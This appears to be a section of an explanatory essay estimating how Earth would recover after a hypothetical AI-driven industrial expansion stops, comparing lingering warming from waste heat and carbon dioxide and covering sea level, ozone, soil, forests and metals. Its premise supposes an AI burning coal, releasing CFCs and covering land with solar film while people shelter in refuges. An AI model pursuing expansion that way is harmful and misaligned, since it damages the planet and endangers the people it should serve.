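Held, Winton and colleagues (2010), in *Probing the Fast and Slow Components of Global Warming*, tested how a climate model cools when the causes of warming are removed. They let greenhouse gases and other influences warm the model until 2100, then held those influences steady until 2300. In separate runs starting in 2000, 2100, 2200 and 2300, they abruptly returned the influences to their 1860 levels. In the last three runs, the surface quickly cooled by 2.6 or 2.7 °C, with almost two-thirds of the remaining cooling happening every three to five years. Some warming persisted because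 the deep ocean had warmed and was slowly releasing its heat. This persistent warming was greater when the model had been warm for longer, rising from 0.1 °C in the 2000 run to 0.4 °C in the 2100 run and 1.4 °C in the 2300 run.

A two-layer ocean model reproduces this behaviour. In *The physics of climate change* (2018), the upper layer adjusts in about six years and the deep layer in about 600. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011) adds that if heat spreads downwards by diffusion, the delay grows with the square of climate sensitivity, so a planet that warms easily also takes much longer to cool.

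For waste heat, the upper-ocean model used earlier needs only one addition, a flow of heat between the two layers. Climate models typically put this at about 0.7 watts per square metre for each degree of difference. After the machines stop, the warming is

T = (T₀ − R) × e^(−t/4.4) + R × e^(−t/730)

where T₀ is the surface warming at the moment they stop, t is the time since then in years, and R is the remnant, about a third of the deep ocean's warming. The surface would lose half of the fast part in about three years.

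### How carbon dioxide would leave

Plants and surface water take up some carbon dioxide within years, but most of it has to dissolve in the sea and mix downwards. Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009) compared nine models of this process in *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*. After a release of 1,000 billion tons of carbon, the ocean took about 250 years to absorb most of what it could, and about 20% of the release stayed in the air. After 5,000 billion tons, it took about 450 years and about 35% stayed in the air, because seawater absorbs a smaller share of added carbon dioxide the more it already holds.

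Slower chemical reactions then remove the rest. The acidified sea dissolves chalky sediment on its floor, which lets the water take up more gas. Archer (1997) estimated that this removes 9 to 15% of the original release over roughly 6,000 years, and that similar rocks on land remove another 3 to 8% over about 8,000. The last 8% or so has to react with rocks such as basalt, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. As a precedent, Archer and his co-authors note that the planet took around 150,000 years to recover after a sudden release of carbon warmed it about 55 million years ago.

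Earth would therefore stay warm long after emissions stopped. Solomon, Plattner and colleagues (2009), in *Irreversible climate change due to carbon dioxide emissions*, used a model in which emissions grew until carbon dioxide reached levels between 450 and 1,200 ppm, then stopped. Until the year 3000, the temperature in every case stayed within about half a degree of its level when emissions stopped. Carbon dioxide trapped less heat as its level fell, but the ocean also absorbed less heat as it warmed, and the two changes nearly cancelled.

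### Six degrees from each cause

The difference between waste heat and carbon dioxide is clearest when each has warmed the surface by the same amount, 6 °C. In the table's first column, waste heat has kept the surface that warm for 50 years, which has warmed the deep ocean by about 0.6 °C. In the second, it has done so for several thousand years, and the deep ocean has warmed fully. In the third, an industry has burned about 5,000 billion tons of carbon, which raises carbon dioxide to around 2,500 ppm and warms the surface by about 6 °C within a few decades.

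| Time since the industry stopped | Waste heat for 50 years | Waste heat for thousands of years | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 °C | 6 °C | 6 °C |
| 10 years | 0.8 °C | 2.4 °C | about 6 °C |
| 100 years | 0.2 °C | 1.7 °C | about 6 °C |
| 1,000 years | less than 0.1 °C | 0.5 °C | about 6 °C |

The waste-heat columns come from the formula above. The last column combines the two-layer ocean with the rates at which carbon left the air in the models that Archer and his co-authors compared. After 1,000 years, nearly 40% of the carbon would still be in the air, for a total of about 1,200 ppm of carbon dioxide. The deep ocean would also have warmed by then, so the remaining carbon dioxide would still keep the surface about 6 °C warmer. After 10,000 years, the warming might be down to 3 °C.

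If the expansion stopped after 50 years of waste heat, people in a refuge would need enough food and spare parts to hold out for about a decade. Adults who had moved to the mountains could expect to see the lowlands become bearable again. Fields in the far north could lose most of their extra warmth within ten years, so farmers there would have to move south before frost began to kill their crops.

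The carbon dioxide would outlast any store of food, so a refuge from that kind of warming would have to support people for about 40 generations. A cool valley with good soil would be far more useful than a well-stocked tunnel. Rainfall would matter as much as temperature. According to Solomon and colleagues, 2 °C of warming would cut dry-season rain by nearly 20% in southern Europe, northern Africa and western Australia. If the loss grew in proportion to warming, 6 °C would cut it by more than half. By comparison, rainfall fell by about 10% in the American Dust Bowl of the 1930s.

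The waste-heat columns are somewhat optimistic, because Held and colleagues left out the carbon that a hot planet releases from thawing ground, wetlands and warm seas. Kaufhold and colleagues (2025) included it in simulations of the next thousand years, in *Interplay between climate and carbon cycle feedbacks could substantially enhance future warming*. When they assumed 5 °C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide instead of 3 °C, the peak warming more than doubled, and about half of the extra came from released carbon dioxide and methane. If 6 °C of warming from waste heat released 300 billion tons of carbon into today's air as carbon dioxide, about 1.2 °C of warming would remain after the machines' heat faded. The carbon dioxide column could also be too low. In the model behind *Temporary carbon storage can mitigate slow-responding climate changes*, temperatures hardly change for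 a century after emissions stop but then rise slowly, probably because frozen ground keeps thawing.

An AI that burned coal early and switched to fusion later would warm Earth with both carbon dioxide and waste heat. Much of that warming would fade in the first ten years after the expansion stopped, and survivors might wrongly expect the rest, caused by carbon dioxide, to fade soon too.

### Ice sheets and sea level

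Ice lags far behind temperature during both warming and cooling. Smith, Bilge and colleagues (2026), in *Response of ice sheets, sea-ice and sea level*, warmed a simulated Earth by up to 5 °C, held emissions at zero for 50 years and then removed carbon dioxide from the air. Arctic sea ice began to return as the planet cooled. Antarctic sea ice had kept shrinking after emissions stopped, and it didn't simply grow back. Sea level kept rising even during carbon dioxide removal, and the rise slowed only over centuries.

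Some of Greenland's ice might not return. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Stability of the Greenland Ice Sheet* describes simulations of up to 100,000 years in which the ice sheet starts at various sizes in a pre-industrial climate and settles at 100%, 50%, 30% or 20% of its full size. Once it has lost between 17% and 30% of its ice, it shrinks to one of the smaller sizes even if the old temperatures return, partly because a lower surface lies in warmer air. Melting the whole ice sheet would raise the sea by 7 metres, so if it settled at half its full size, the sea would stay 3.5 metres higher.

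Fifty years of waste heat probably wouldn't melt that much of Greenland, but a thousand years of warming from carbon dioxide could. *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025) cites low-confidence projections of more than 15 metres of sea-level rise by 2300 under very high emissions, an average of about 5 centimetres a year. Villagers could move their houses uphill at that pace, but the sea would cover river deltas, which have some of the best soil in the world. About a billion people now live less than 10 metres above the sea.

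### Air, soil and living things

Ozone would recover from rocket pollution fairly quickly, because air sinks out of the stratosphere within a few years and carries most of the soot and chlorine from launches with it. CFCs last much longer, because only strong ultraviolet light high in the stratosphere breaks them up. CFC-12, one of the most common, lasts about 100 years on average. If an AI had tripled the amount of CFC-12 in the air, it would take about 110 years to return to today's level, and survivors would need extra protection from the sun for several generations.

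Acid rain would end within weeks of the last smelter closing, though acid soil can take decades or longer to recover. Caesium-137 loses half its radioactivity every 30 years, so about a thousandth would be left after 300 years. Lead doesn't decay, so a field with too much of it would stay poisoned until the soil washed away or someone buried it. Soil forms so slowly that 30 centimetres of lost topsoil would take at least 3,000 years to replace, but survivors could make small plots fertile within a few years by adding compost and manure.

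Forests recover faster if some trees are still standing nearby. In the tropics, abandoned farmland next to old forest can regain most of its former biomass in a little over a century. But if solar film had covered an area 1,000 kilometres across, seeds would have to travel 500 kilometres to reach the middle. Trees that spread at 200 to 500 metres a year, as many did after the last ice age, would take 1,000 to 2,500 years to get there. People could shorten that a great deal by carrying seeds in and planting them.

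Lost species would take longer to replace than any other part of the living world. After the worst mass extinctions in the fossil record, new species took millions of years to evolve, about 10 million in some cases. Farmers wouldn't have to wait that long for insects to pollinate crops and microbes to rot dead plants. If hardy kinds of both survived, they would probably spread again within decades.

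### What would not come back

Fossil fuels, once burned, would not be replaced in time to be useful to people. Much of the world's coal began as swamp forest about 300 million years ago, and new deposits would take millions of years to form. Peat forms faster but gains only about a millimetre a year, so a bog could provide a village with some fuel but could never support a steel industry.

Earth would also permanently lose any water that escaped to space in a moist greenhouse, but if the whole ocean took 500 million years to escape, 1,000 years of loss would lower the sea by only about 7 millimetres. A runaway greenhouse might be impossible to undo, because an atmosphere full of steam absorbs more sunlight than today's air, perhaps enough to stay hot after the machines had stopped.

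Mining and smelting move metal atoms without destroying them, so a later society would lose copper only if the AI launched it off the planet or scattered it too thinly to collect. Uranium is an exception, since a reactor splits its atoms into other elements.

How much metal the survivors got would therefore depend on how the expansion ended. An industry that levelled off would keep its metal in use, and one that left might take some with it. If an industry running on one petawatt of Binder's solar power broke down, it would leave nearly 900 million tons of copper, or about 90 tons each for 10 million people. Steel sheet a millimetre thick rusts through in a few decades outdoors, but copper wire of that thickness can last for centuries. People who came out of the mountains after 1,000 years would find most of the thin steel turned to rust, which they could smelt like iron ore if they had enough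 charcoal.
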